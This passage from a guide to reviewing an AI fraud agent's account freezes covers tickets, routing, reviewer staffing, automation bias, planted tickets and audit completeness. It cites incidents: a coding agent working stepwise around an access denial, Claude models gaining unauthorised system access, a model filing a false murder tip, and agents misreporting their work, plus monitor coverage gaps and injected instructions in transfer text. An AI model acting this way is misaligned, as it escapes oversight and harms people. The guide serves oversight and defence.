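| What the agent did | Froze account A-7731 at 02:14; stopped all outgoing payments |
| Record | Link to F-1042 |
| Evidence | Three transfers to payee P-448, first paid at 01:58; phone D-206, first seen at 01:51; freeze rule, version 4 |
| Time left to undo | Staff can lift the freeze at any time; the next scheduled payment, at 13:00, will fail if it is still in place |
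| Reviewer | Fraud analyst on the morning shift; after the deadline, the team's lead |
| Deadline | 12:00 |
| Possible verdicts | Rule: followed, broken or cannot tell. Freeze: right, mistaken or cannot tell. Result: kept, narrowed, lifted or passed on |

Like the record, the ticket uses references instead of names, because more people can usually open a ticket than read the audit trail.

The time left to undo an action should determine the review deadline, but it is easy to forget. A deleted file might be recoverable until the last backup expires. It may already be too late to undo an email, in which case the ticket should make clear that the reviewer's job is to limit the damage.

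The verdicts have separate parts so that the firm can tell an agent that broke a rule from a bad rule, since the two need different repairs. In F-1042, the agent followed the rule and still froze the wrong customer, which a choice between "approve" and "reject" would not record. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for work shared between people and agents, likewise treats approval, rejection, modification and a request for changes as structured entries, not free comments. It also provides for recording a person's edit as an exact difference with a reason. If the analyst narrowed F-1042 to stop only transfers to new payees, the ticket would hold the old scope, the new scope and his reason for the change.

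CHAP also requires that software can distinguish a person who declines to decide from silence or a timeout. This matters for review tickets because some ticketing software can close old tickets automatically, and a firm that left this feature on could count neglected freezes as reviewed. An overdue ticket should stay open and move to somebody more senior.

### Routing and grouping

Every ticket needs an owner. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the person or role that owns each consequential decision, since otherwise an escalation cannot end in a verdict that anyone answers for. A role is usually the better choice for a firm that works in shifts, provided that the rota shows who holds it at any hour. The constructed firm might route its tickets like this:

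| Event | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk freeze | Fraud analyst on shift | Noon, or an hour before the account's next scheduled payment if that is earlier |
| Freeze that failed, or whose outcome stays unknown | Engineer and fraud lead on call, by telephone | 15 minutes |
| Unusually many freezes in an hour under one rule | Engineer and fraud lead on call, by telephone | 15 minutes |
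| Customer's complaint about a freeze | An analyst who has not already reviewed it | Same day |
| Low-risk freeze in the random sample | Fraud analyst | Three working days |

If a customer's rent is due to leave the account at 06:00, before the morning shift begins, the ticket has to go to whoever is on call. The recipient also needs the power to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists among its controls the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke tool access and roll back staged actions. A fraud lead who learns at 03:00 that a faulty update is freezing hundreds of accounts should be able to switch the agent off without waking a manager for permission.

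Severity should be based on facts from the gateway or the account system, such as the scope of the freeze and the payments due. If the agent chose the severity, it could unintentionally send its worst mistakes to the slowest queue.

Grouping related actions in one ticket saves work and sometimes reveals a pattern that no single action would. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes an OpenAI coding agent that met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. The agent built its payload in small steps, none of which looked obviously wrong alone, before settling on a method that respected the restriction. A reviewer who received a separate ticket for each step could easily have approved them all.

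The fraud agent's freezes can sensibly be grouped by customer, by payee, or by the rule change that led to them. It seems best to open a ticket for each freeze and link the tickets in a group under a parent ticket, so that the sweep can still check every action separately. The analyst can read the evidence once but should enter a verdict for each freeze, because only one customer in a group of twenty may really have had a new phone.

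### Keeping the agent out of the ticketing software

The agent should not open, edit or close tickets about its own actions. If it had to open them, the review of a bad freeze would depend on the agent reporting it, and Smyth and colleagues' study of misleading reports by coding agents is a good reason not to rely on that. An agent that could edit tickets might shorten the evidence or move the deadline, and one that could close them would be judging its own actions. Even without scheming, a model told to clear a backlog might close its own tickets because that is the quickest way to do so.

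The firm can enforce the rule through permissions. The worker's login can create tickets and add updates, only staff logins can enter a verdict or change a deadline, and the agent's login has no access. The engineers who run the agent may read the tickets but should not close them. The agent may still request a review through the gateway when it is unsure about a freeze. Such a request can add a ticket but never cancel one.

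The ticket should quote and label any text that the agent wrote or copied from a customer. A thief can write anything in the reference line of a transfer, including instructions for any language model the analyst uses to summarise the ticket.

### A ticket for every action, or only for flagged ones

The alternative to ticketing every action in a class is to have a monitor, often another AI model, examine all the actions and open a ticket only when one looks wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends turning a monitor's error rates into an expected number of cases for people to review, which depends on how many actions there are and how many of them are bad. If N is the number of actions, p the share that are mistaken, c the share of mistakes that the monitor flags and f the share of correct actions that it flags by error, then

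expected tickets = N × [p × c + (1 − p) × f].

About 3% of the constructed firm's 8,000 low-risk freezes are mistaken. A monitor that flags 80% of the mistakes and 5% of the correct freezes would produce 580 tickets, 192 of them for real mistakes. This is much better for customers than the random sample of 400, in which the analysts found only 12 mistakes. If only 0.3% of the freezes were mistaken, the monitor would still produce about 418 tickets, but only 19 would be for real mistakes, and analysts might well start dismissing its flags without much thought.

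The monitor would miss 48 of the 240 mistakes, but the firm could learn that number only by checking freezes the monitor had passed. It therefore needs to keep a random sample of those freezes for review. A sample of 400 would contain two or three of the missed mistakes on average, enough to show that the monitor misses some but too few to estimate precisely how many.

At the same rates, 60 of the 2,000 high-risk freezes would be mistaken, and the monitor would miss 12 of them, leaving those customers locked out with no review unless they complained. The real number would probably be higher, because a monitor is good at spotting actions that break a rule or don't fit the evidence, and F-1042 did neither. A new phone and a new payee would look as suspicious to the monitor as they did to the agent. The analyst discovered the mistake only by phoning the customer. So the constructed firm should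 ticket every high-risk freeze and add a monitor for the low-risk ones.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* divides the work similarly, but also assigns novel and low-confidence actions to human reviewers. That suggests also creating tickets for cases such as the first hundred freezes under any new version of the rule.

#### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

Creating a ticket for every action is impossible at some volumes. By March 2026, OpenAI had monitored the coding agents its staff use for five months, and IT Brief UK reports that the system had examined tens of millions of sessions. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of its end. It assigns a category and a severity, and alerts a team if the session looks suspicious. The 30 minutes does not include the time a person takes to respond.

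About 1,000 sessions, or roughly seven a day, triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of these came from OpenAI's own staff deliberately testing the system. People saw fewer than one session in 10,000 at this level, which a small team can manage. No real session reached the highest level.

OpenAI acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in real traffic. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but this is a fairly easy test because employees report only what they notice. The monitor covered slightly more than 99.9% of traffic. The rest came mainly from bespoke or local setups, which are probably not a random sample, since an unusual setup may also lack other safeguards.

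A review after the session cannot stop actions the agent took during it. OpenAI said a faster monitor might eventually check actions before they happen. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that it had extended this kind of monitoring to all of the model's tool-using work for outside customers, and that this required significant computing power.

#### Anthropic's blocking classifier

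In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor the company built in response. A *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories, checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

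The order makes sense for evaluations, where a task ended by mistake can be rerun with little lost except time. A payments firm could not treat customers that way, because mistakenly blocking a freeze might let a theft go through. Each block also needs its own record and owner. In its account of the classifier, Anthropic does not specify whether a particular person must answer each alert by a deadline, as with a review ticket.

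Anthropic deployed a similar classifier in some of its higher-risk training environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching the model to evade it. The company also found that its automated monitors had correctly flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers had marked some of them as false positives, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The constructed firm could take a similar step by requiring a written reason whenever an analyst dismisses an alert and having a second analyst review some of the dismissals.

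Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had run. Its monitoring of other internal work also relied partly on sampling. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that summarised the company's August risk report, one monitor checked 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding agents. However accurate such a monitor is, it cannot flag anything in the calls it does not check.

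In August, while gathering material for an outside review, Anthropic came across transcripts that its first search had missed and found a fourth incident, which had taken place in January. This was possible because the transcripts still existed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million picked out by that search. This turned up the same four incidents. A firm that creates tickets only for flagged actions can likewise run a better monitor over its old records, though a review seven months late is not much use to the people affected.

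### Automated response in security products

Security software has for years acted automatically against suspected intruders, in ways similar to freezing an account. Microsoft says automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender products, can cut a device off from the network or disable a user's account during an attack. The company says it keeps the confidence level for these actions at 99% or higher, based on production data, and that a security team can undo all of them. Even at 99%, about 100 of the constructed firm's 10,000 monthly freezes would be wrong.

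Defender acts within an *incident*, a case file that groups related warnings, so analysts have a place to review the action from the start. The incident gets a tag in the security team's queue and a yellow banner across its page. According to Microsoft's guide to the results, a summary card lists the automatic actions and the accounts and devices they affected. Analysts can release a device or re-enable a user from the same page, but Microsoft warns them to finish investigating first, because an early release could let the attacker resume. For the same reason, the analyst on F-1042 was right to telephone the customer before he lifted the freeze.

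A tag and a banner make an automatic action hard to overlook, but neither requires anyone to decide whether the action was correct. An analyst can close the incident as a genuine attack without considering whether one of the five disabled accounts belonged to an innocent colleague. The firm would need to add a verdict for each action.

It is also easy to consult the wrong log in Defender. Microsoft's *The Action center* describes a history page that serves as an audit log, shows whether each action was manual or automated, and lets staff with the right roles undo some actions. But according to the guide to results, the history does not show whether a containment is still in force, so analysts have to check another tab. One of the event tables records the traffic that a containment blocked, not the containment itself, so a contained laptop that sent nothing would have no entry there. A review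 ticket should therefore show the account's current state as well as the action taken.

Palo Alto Networks' *Automation audit log*, for its Cortex XDR product, records every run of an automation rule, including failed and paused ones. Each entry gives the warning that triggered the rule, the rule's identifier and a version number that changes whenever someone edits the rule. That number would have shown which version applied to F-1042. The log has no field for a reviewer or a verdict, so a firm that wants its automated blocks reviewed has to connect the log to its own ticketing software.

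### Review after emergency access

Software companies have a longer tradition of reviewing every action of one kind, whether or not it looks suspicious. When normal access controls fail, engineers may need to bypass them using *breakglass* access, named after the glass over a fire alarm. The engineer acts first and colleagues review the action afterwards, as with a freeze at 02:14.

Barrett, Joyner and colleagues describe the practice at Google in *Design for Least Privilege*. Teams usually review their own breakglass events, perhaps at a weekly meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice when someone repeatedly opens a resource they don't need. A central group looks for outside attackers, because an intruder who moves from team to team may leave only one or two odd events in each. The constructed firm could divide its reviews similarly, with analysts judging single freezes and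 a separate group looking for patterns across all of them.

Barrett and colleagues also have staff attach a ticket or case number to sensitive actions in a structured field. When a support worker opens a customer's payment details, software can check that the details belong to the customer in the case. The firm's sweep could likewise check that the account in R-2210 matches the one in F-1042.

Cloud companies' guidance adds an alarm for access that isn't linked to a case. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* recommends linking each request for emergency access to an emergency the company is already tracking, and notifying the security team of any activity outside a tracked emergency. Google Cloud gives a sample rule that checks the emergency accounts every hour and emails the security team if it finds any login, failed login or password change.

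Reviewing everything works here largely because emergencies are rare. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture that takes audits seriously, reviews can turn into rubber stamps and breakglass access can become routine. For an AI agent that makes 2,000 high-risk freezes a month, such actions are routine from the start. When a task keeps requiring breakglass access, Barrett and colleagues recommend building a safer tool for it. The equivalent for the fraud agent is to fix the rule that triggers the freezes. If analysts keep lifting freezes on customers who have just bought a new phone, the firm should change what the agent counts as suspicious, so that those customers aren't frozen and analysts don't have to review the resulting tickets.

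## Reviewing the tickets

A review ticket helps a customer only if somebody reads it carefully and in time. Before hiring reviewers, a firm can largely calculate whether they will have enough time. Keeping them attentive is harder, because most automated actions are correct, and a reviewer who approves correct actions all day gets into the habit of approving.

### How many people the queue needs

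Suppose an analyst at the example payments firm takes six minutes on average to review a freeze. If all 10,000 freezes in a month had a ticket, the reviews would take 1,000 hours. After leave, training and meetings, an analyst has about 120 working hours a month, and the firm plans to fill 85% of them, or 102 hours, with tickets. The firm would therefore need about 10 analysts.

Reviewing every high-risk freeze and 5% of the low-risk ones takes 240 hours. That is too much for two analysts, but three would have enough time to raise the share of low-risk freezes reviewed to 10%.

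| Policy at the constructed firm | Tickets a month | Hours | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every freeze | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| All high-risk, 5% of low-risk | 2,400 | 240 | 3 |
| All high-risk, 10% of low-risk | 2,800 | 280 | 3 |
| The same, with 18 minutes for each high-risk freeze | 2,800 | 680 | 7 |

The six-minute review time is the least certain number here. The review of F-1042 took 18 minutes, including the call to the customer. If every high-risk freeze needs a call like that, the firm needs seven analysts. By budgeting six minutes, it has in effect decided that analysts won't phone most customers. The firm should time a few hundred real reviews before settling on a figure.

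Three analysts also can't cover every hour of the week. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 730 hours a month, or six people, so the firm needs someone on call at night for urgent tickets.

The larger sample improves the firm's estimate more than it helps customers. If 24 of the 800 sampled freezes are mistakes, the estimate is still 240 wrong freezes a month, but the 95% confidence interval narrows from roughly 140–410 to roughly 160–350. Analysts would still never see about 216 of those mistakes, down from about 228 with the smaller sample. A sample can also miss a fault that affects only a few people. If a bug wrongly freezes five customers' accounts, a 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of them. With twenty customers the chance is 88%, but analysts would typically see only two cases and might not connect them.

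### Why a nearly full queue is slow

It may seem wasteful to leave 15% of the analysts' time unfilled. But tickets arrive unevenly, and an analyst with nothing to do at three in the afternoon cannot save that time for the next morning's rush. In the simplest standard model of a queue, one analyst handles tickets that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. If *u* is the share of the analyst's time that tickets fill, then

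average wait before a review starts = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u).

If each review takes six minutes, a ticket waits an average of 6 minutes when the analyst is busy half the time and 34 minutes when the analyst is busy 85% of the time. The average wait is nearly two hours at 95% and almost ten hours at 99%. Going from 85% to 99% adds about a sixth to the work but makes the wait 17 times as long. Tickets would wait less at each level if three analysts shared one queue, but the wait would still climb steeply as the analysts approached full capacity.

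Reviewers also need spare time to clear a backlog. The constructed firm's three analysts have 360 working hours a month and 280 hours of tickets, which leaves at most 80 hours for anything extra. If a faulty update produced 500 extra tickets, or 50 hours of work, they would need almost three weeks to catch up. If routine tickets already filled 95% of their time, they would need nearly three months.

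The formula understates the morning backlog because the agent works all night and most of the analysts don't. About 39 high-risk freezes would accumulate between 18:00 and 08:00. Two analysts could clear them in about two hours at six minutes per ticket. At 18 minutes per ticket, they would finish shortly before 14:00, and some customers would wait well past the noon deadline. When the team falls behind, it should postpone the low-risk sample and work through the high-risk tickets in order of deadline. It should still review the postponed tickets later, because a sample that omits the busiest days doesn't represent the month.

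### The false police tip of July 2026

A real case from 2026 involved a delay of months. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Nobody had asked it to contact the police.

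The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, according to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News story carried by 102.5 The Bone. The page did not describe a suspect, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out, and the model left the name and contact fields empty.

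Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Police say the company told them on 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases that the company says had minimal real-world impact. That seems a fair description of the outcome, but the impact was minimal because the tip went to the department's spam folder. If it had reached a detective, he might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist, or begun to suspect an innocent man who lived on that street.

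The evidence survived, since Anthropic could still quote the model's message in October, but it seems nobody had a deadline for reviewing it. The sorting method used for the constructed fraud agent would require approval before a model sent the police a message about a murder, because such a message is hard to take back and could seriously hurt somebody. Even a ticket due by noon the next day would have let Anthropic warn the department within hours.

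A reviewer could still have missed the tip among many harmless form submissions. The software should therefore base a ticket's severity partly on the recipient, and treat any message to a police force, court or hospital as urgent.

A better instruction might have prevented the tip. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes between auditing after the fact, live monitoring and *steering*, which means setting an agent's task, constraints and permissions before it starts. It considers all three necessary but limited. In this case, Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but left it free to submit forms. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations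 until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### How well people review automated decisions

Reviewers can handle tickets promptly and still review them poorly. One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. Expertise reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard diagnostic categories. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, but the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of images when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

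The largest body of evidence here on people supervising AI agents comes from Anthropic's study of permission prompts in Claude Code. Users approved 97% of the prompts, but that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

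The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rejection rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default in its own product. The testers were also working in a test environment, not on projects they cared about, so they may have had little reason to be careful. A permission prompt interrupts someone doing something else, while reviewing tickets is the fraud analyst's job. An analyst would probably do better than 13.6%, though it would be unwise to assume much more. Even the people in Dai and colleagues' study, who knew they were looking for altered records, missed most of them.

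More encouragingly, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Some of these rejections surely reflect taste rather than a danger the user spotted, but people still seem to look harder at an occasional decision with visible consequences than at one of many routine commands. This is a reason to open fewer tickets and to put enough evidence in each for the reviewer to make a real decision.

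People who get too many requests also find ways to avoid them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue". By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some or all shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An analyst with 60 tickets and an hour left in her shift is similarly tempted to click "freeze right" on every ticket without reviewing it.

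### Planted tickets

A firm can check whether its analysts are paying attention by planting tickets whose answers it already knows. Airport security services similarly project images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

Planted tickets are useful partly because mistakes are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in simulated baggage images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. At the constructed firm, about three freezes in a hundred are mistaken, so an analyst can go a morning without seeing a mistaken freeze.

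Wolfe and colleagues later found, in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people stay alert through the long stretches that followed. This suggests telling analysts soon after each planted ticket whether they got it right. But looking for a tool in an image is fairly different from judging a customer's transfers, so the firm would have to test whether the effect carries over.

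Suppose the constructed firm plants 40 mistaken freezes in a month, which takes four hours of analysts' time. If the analysts catch 30, their catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. The firm can use this rate to correct its other figures. The analysts found 24 mistakes in the low-risk sample, so at a 75% catch rate the sample contained about 32, and there were about 320 wrong low-risk freezes a month instead of 240. Error rates from human review are too low if reviewers miss mistakes, and without planted tickets the firm can't tell by how much.

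Each planted freeze needs a dummy account and a colleague to answer the phone, because a good analyst may call the customer. The software has to mark these freezes in the audit trail, hidden from analysts, so that nobody later counts them as real. The firm should also plant freezes that are plainly correct. Otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by calling every suspicious-looking ticket a mistake.

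### Second reviewers and hidden recommendations

A second reviewer helps most if the two people make different errors. If each analyst independently missed 30% of mistakes, together they would miss only 9%, but in practice they read the same record and tend to miss the same mistakes. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals in a simulated flight task. The crews were as likely as the individuals to overlook a problem the automation had not reported, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction from it.

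In Anthropic's permission study, the classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only 6 of those. Here too, having a person review what a filter lets through added very little, at least under those conditions.

The second analyst should therefore work separately, without seeing the first verdict. Repeating a random tenth of the constructed firm's high-risk reviews would take 20 hours a month, which its three analysts could just about manage. The firm would learn how often two people disagree about the same freeze. If they disagree often, the rule is probably unclear, and retraining one of the analysts won't fix that.

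Another remedy is to hide the AI's advice until the reviewer has formed an opinion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two related designs with 199 people, who had to choose an ingredient swap that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal. People who had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it accepted wrong advice less often than people who immediately received the advice with an explanation. Participants also tended to dislike the designs that helped most. A firm that introduces such a design should expect its analysts to complain, and shouldn't take the complaints as evidence that the design has failed.

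Hiding the recommendation works less well for a ticket than for advice, because the analyst already knows that the agent froze the account. The example firm can hide the fraud score and the agent's stated reasons until the analyst enters a provisional verdict, then let him revise it and record both verdicts. It could also mix in some accounts that the agent examined and left alone, without telling the analyst which are which. That would take extra time, but it would force him to judge from the transfers and might reveal thefts the agent had missed.

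### Reversal rates and very fast closures

Some warning signs are easy to collect because the ticketing software already has the data. The *reversal rate* is the share of reviewed actions that reviewers undo or narrow. In the constructed example, it should be around 3%. Each of the three analysts handles about 930 tickets a month, so each should reverse about 28 freezes, though anything between 18 and 38 could easily be chance. If the software assigns tickets at random, so that no analyst gets mostly easy ones, an analyst who reverses only eight is probably not looking closely.

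A low reversal rate for the whole team is harder to interpret. The agent may be very good, or the analysts may be approving its freezes without checking them. Planted tickets with known mistakes can show which. If analysts reverse 1% of real freezes but catch 90% of the planted mistakes, the low rate is probably due mostly to the agent's accuracy. If they catch only 20%, the firm can learn almost nothing about the agent from the reversal rate.

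Closing times are also a useful check. Nobody can read the record of a high-risk freeze, let alone phone the customer, in 20 seconds. A team lead should look at a run of closures this fast, and the software can send some of them to a second analyst. But closing time makes a bad target, because if the firm punished fast closures, analysts could leave tickets open longer without reviewing them any more carefully.

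Anthropic's study found a decline over long sessions, so tickets from early and late in a shift are also worth comparing. An analyst who spends six minutes on each ticket finishes the fiftieth after five hours. Permission prompts take seconds, so the effect on tickets may be quite different, but the example firm can check by spreading its planted tickets across the day. If the catch rate drops late in the shift, shorter turns on the queue are worth trying before hiring more people.

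### Using AI to sort and summarise tickets

Because people are slow and get tired, a firm may want a language model to read the tickets first. But the model's conclusion is another statement by an AI system, so somebody has to check it.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI trading agents, proposes a way around this. Ordinary software, without a language model, keeps the records, reruns decisions on the same inputs and compares the trading agent's books with the broker's. An *audit sub-agent* built on a language model then reads this material, picks out cases, reconstructs the order of events and drafts findings. A human auditor or supervisor signs off on the findings.

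The central rule is that every finding must cite the records it rests on and state how strong each one is as evidence. The trading agent's explanation counts as the weakest evidence, and confirmation from an exchange or broker as the strongest. The auditing sub-agent can read the records but cannot change them or the trading agent. It runs on a different family of models from the trading agent because an auditor built on the same model may share the agent's blind spots. Ren and colleagues note that automation bias weakens human sign-off, so their design directs the human to the cited records instead of the sub-agent's summary.

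In their invented example, a trading agent believes it owns 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. Subtraction is enough to find that discrepancy. The language model becomes useful afterwards, when somebody has to work out which message or belief led to the trade.

For F-1042, such a sub-agent could put the three transfers, the new phone and the rule version on one page, with a link to the entry behind each fact. It could also note that version 4 of the rule had replaced version 3 the evening before, and find twelve other freezes under the new version. That might save the analyst several minutes and give him time to make a phone call. But the sub-agent's draft could not have mentioned the builder, because he was not in any record. The sub-agent should therefore not be able to close a high-risk ticket, even if its draft sounds confident.

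Ren and colleagues' design is a proposal, and they describe how to test it. One test would introduce known faults into simulated trading and count how many of the affected decisions the sub-agent finds. Another would compare the sub-agent's findings with those of the ordinary software alone.

The surveyed studies give some reason for caution. In one, language models that monitored for breaches of financial rules relied partly on names that revealed each agent's role. When the researchers removed the names, the models' F1 score, which combines missed breaches and false alarms, fell by 8 to 18 points, and a simple trained detector did better. In a second study, on failures of teams of AI agents, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Rerunning a decision is not conclusive either. In a third study, the most advanced models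 repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time, so if an agent froze an account but declined to do so on a second attempt, that would not prove the first decision wrong.

AI sorting can also overlook whole batches of records. The search that missed the fourth of Claude's break-ins relied on an AI agent to get through roughly 141,000 transcripts quickly, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A firm can reduce this risk by using ordinary software to list every ticket and checking that the sub-agent has dealt with each one.

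A sorting model that raises too many false alarms makes the human queue worse. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), an economics paper, models a regulator that uses AI to find violations. In the model, partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. When people have limited time to review what the AI flags, the false alarm rate matters as much as how intensively the AI monitors.

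The constructed firm would soon have this problem. At 85% utilisation, its three analysts have 26 spare hours a month, enough for 260 more tickets. Suppose a monitor checks the 7,200 low-risk freezes outside the sample and catches 80% of the mistakes. If it also flags 5% of the correct freezes, it adds 522 tickets, about twice as many as the analysts have time for, and high-risk customers wait longer. If it flags only 1%, it adds 243 tickets, which the analysts could just fit in, and 173 of those are real mistakes.

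### Audits deter only if the evidence survives

Reviews and audits correct mistakes and may also discourage people from causing them. A manager who expects someone to check the freezes has a reason not to loosen the freeze rule just to improve his figures. This works only if the check could reveal what he did. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper (number 35878, October 2026), Gans and Holden use an economic model to make the general point that more frequent audits deter only if the evidence survives.

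As a simplified example, not taken from their paper, suppose the manager at the constructed firm gains €1,000 from an unauthorised change to the rule and loses €20,000 if an audit proves it. If an auditor examines one change in ten and the evidence always survives, the manager's expected loss is €2,000, so the change isn't worth the risk. If he can destroy the evidence in 96% of cases, his expected loss falls to €80. Auditing every change would raise it only to €800, which is still less than he gains. More audits would also give him more reason to destroy the evidence.

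Frequent audits help when evidence disappears slowly. If the software deletes supporting data after 30 days, an auditor who comes every three months finds only the last month's data, while one who comes every month can see nearly all of it. Frequent audits don't help when someone deletes an entry within an hour of its being written, or when the software never wrote one.

The argument also assumes that whoever is being audited weighs the chance of getting caught. This fits managers and suppliers better than a fraud agent, which may have no information that anyone reviews its freezes. Before paying for more audits, the constructed firm should pick some old freezes and check how much of the evidence its auditors can still recover.

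## Measuring completeness against a target

A firm that records and reviews its AI system's actions needs to know how often it fails to do so. It can measure the share of all the system's actions that have a full record and, where one is due, a review ticket. The actions that meet this standard are fairly easy to count, but the total is harder because a log doesn't show how many actions are missing from it.

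### Five measures and a worked month

Nian and colleagues give formal definitions of two of the measures. Let S be the set of actions in scope. For each action s, let F(s) be the smallest set of fields that someone needs to reconstruct its effect, and R(s) the set of fields about s that an auditor can recover from the whole trail. An action is *covered* if R(s) contains anything at all. Vertical bars mean "the number of items in", and ∩ picks out the items that two sets share. Then

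action coverage = |covered actions| ÷ |S|

record fidelity = the average, over all covered actions, of |F(s) ∩ R(s)| ÷ |F(s)|.

A firm needs both coverage and fidelity. A log that records every tool call but leaves out the arguments and results can have 100% coverage and a fidelity near zero. Another log might describe a tenth of the actions perfectly and omit the rest.

Neither definition covers review, so a firm that uses tickets needs three more measures:

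ticket coverage = actions with a linked ticket ÷ actions that need one

timeliness = tickets linked within the time limit ÷ all linked tickets

joint rate = actions with every required field and, where due, a ticket linked in time ÷ all actions in scope.

In a hypothetical month, the payments firm opens a ticket for every freeze, as it might while the agent is new. The account system shows 10,000 freezes. The audit trail has records for 9,940 of them, and 9,840 of those records contain every required field. Among the freezes with complete records, 9,790 also had a linked ticket within five minutes. The audit trail contains another 15 records that match no freeze.

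Suppose also that each of the 100 incomplete records lacks one of 20 required fields, but those freezes all got a ticket on time. Of the 50 freezes with a full record but no timely ticket, 40 got one late and 10 never got one.

| Measure | Calculation for the constructed month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | 9,940 ÷ 10,000 | 99.40% |
| Record fidelity | (9,840 + 100 × 19/20) ÷ 9,940 | 99.95% |
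| Ticket coverage | 9,930 ÷ 10,000 | 99.30% |
| Timeliness | 9,890 ÷ 9,930 | 99.60% |
| Joint rate | 9,790 ÷ 10,000 | 97.90% |

The first four results are all above 99%, but 60 freezes have no record, 100 have a record with a missing field, and 50 did not get a ticket in time. No freeze has more than one of these failures, so the joint rate counts all 210 as failures.

Record fidelity looks best because it is an average. One missing field in each of 100 records hardly changes it, but if that field is the scope of the freeze, nobody can tell from those records what the agent stopped. The joint rate therefore counts a partly filled record as a failure.

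In an ordinary month, only 2,400 of the constructed firm's freezes need a ticket, and a full record is enough for the other 7,600.

### Why the count must come from a second writer

If the constructed firm had only its audit trail, it would find 9,840 full records among 9,940, leaving aside the 15 unmatched records, and report that 98.99% were complete. That is higher than the actual share of freezes with a full record, 98.40%, because the calculation leaves out the 60 unrecorded freezes.

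The error can be far larger. If the log lost half of all freezes at random, about 98.99% of the surviving records would still be complete. If the log stopped altogether, the firm would count no actions from it and score 100% on both coverage and fidelity, because Nian and colleagues set both to 100% when there was nothing to record. That convention makes sense for an agent that was switched off all month.

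Something similar could have happened with Anthropic's contractor chats, where one setting disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, and that the gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. As Zhao writes, "No field reveals an event that was never written." Measuring the share of recorded flags that a person reviewed would not have exposed the gap, because this traffic produced no recorded flags.

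The count should therefore come from a second recording system that every action in scope has to reach. For account freezes this is the account system, and for emails it could be the mail gateway. The firm in the constructed example counts the freezes made under the agent's own login. That count would miss a freeze the agent made with a staff password, so the firm should occasionally list all freezes, from any login, and check that staff can account for those made under their own.

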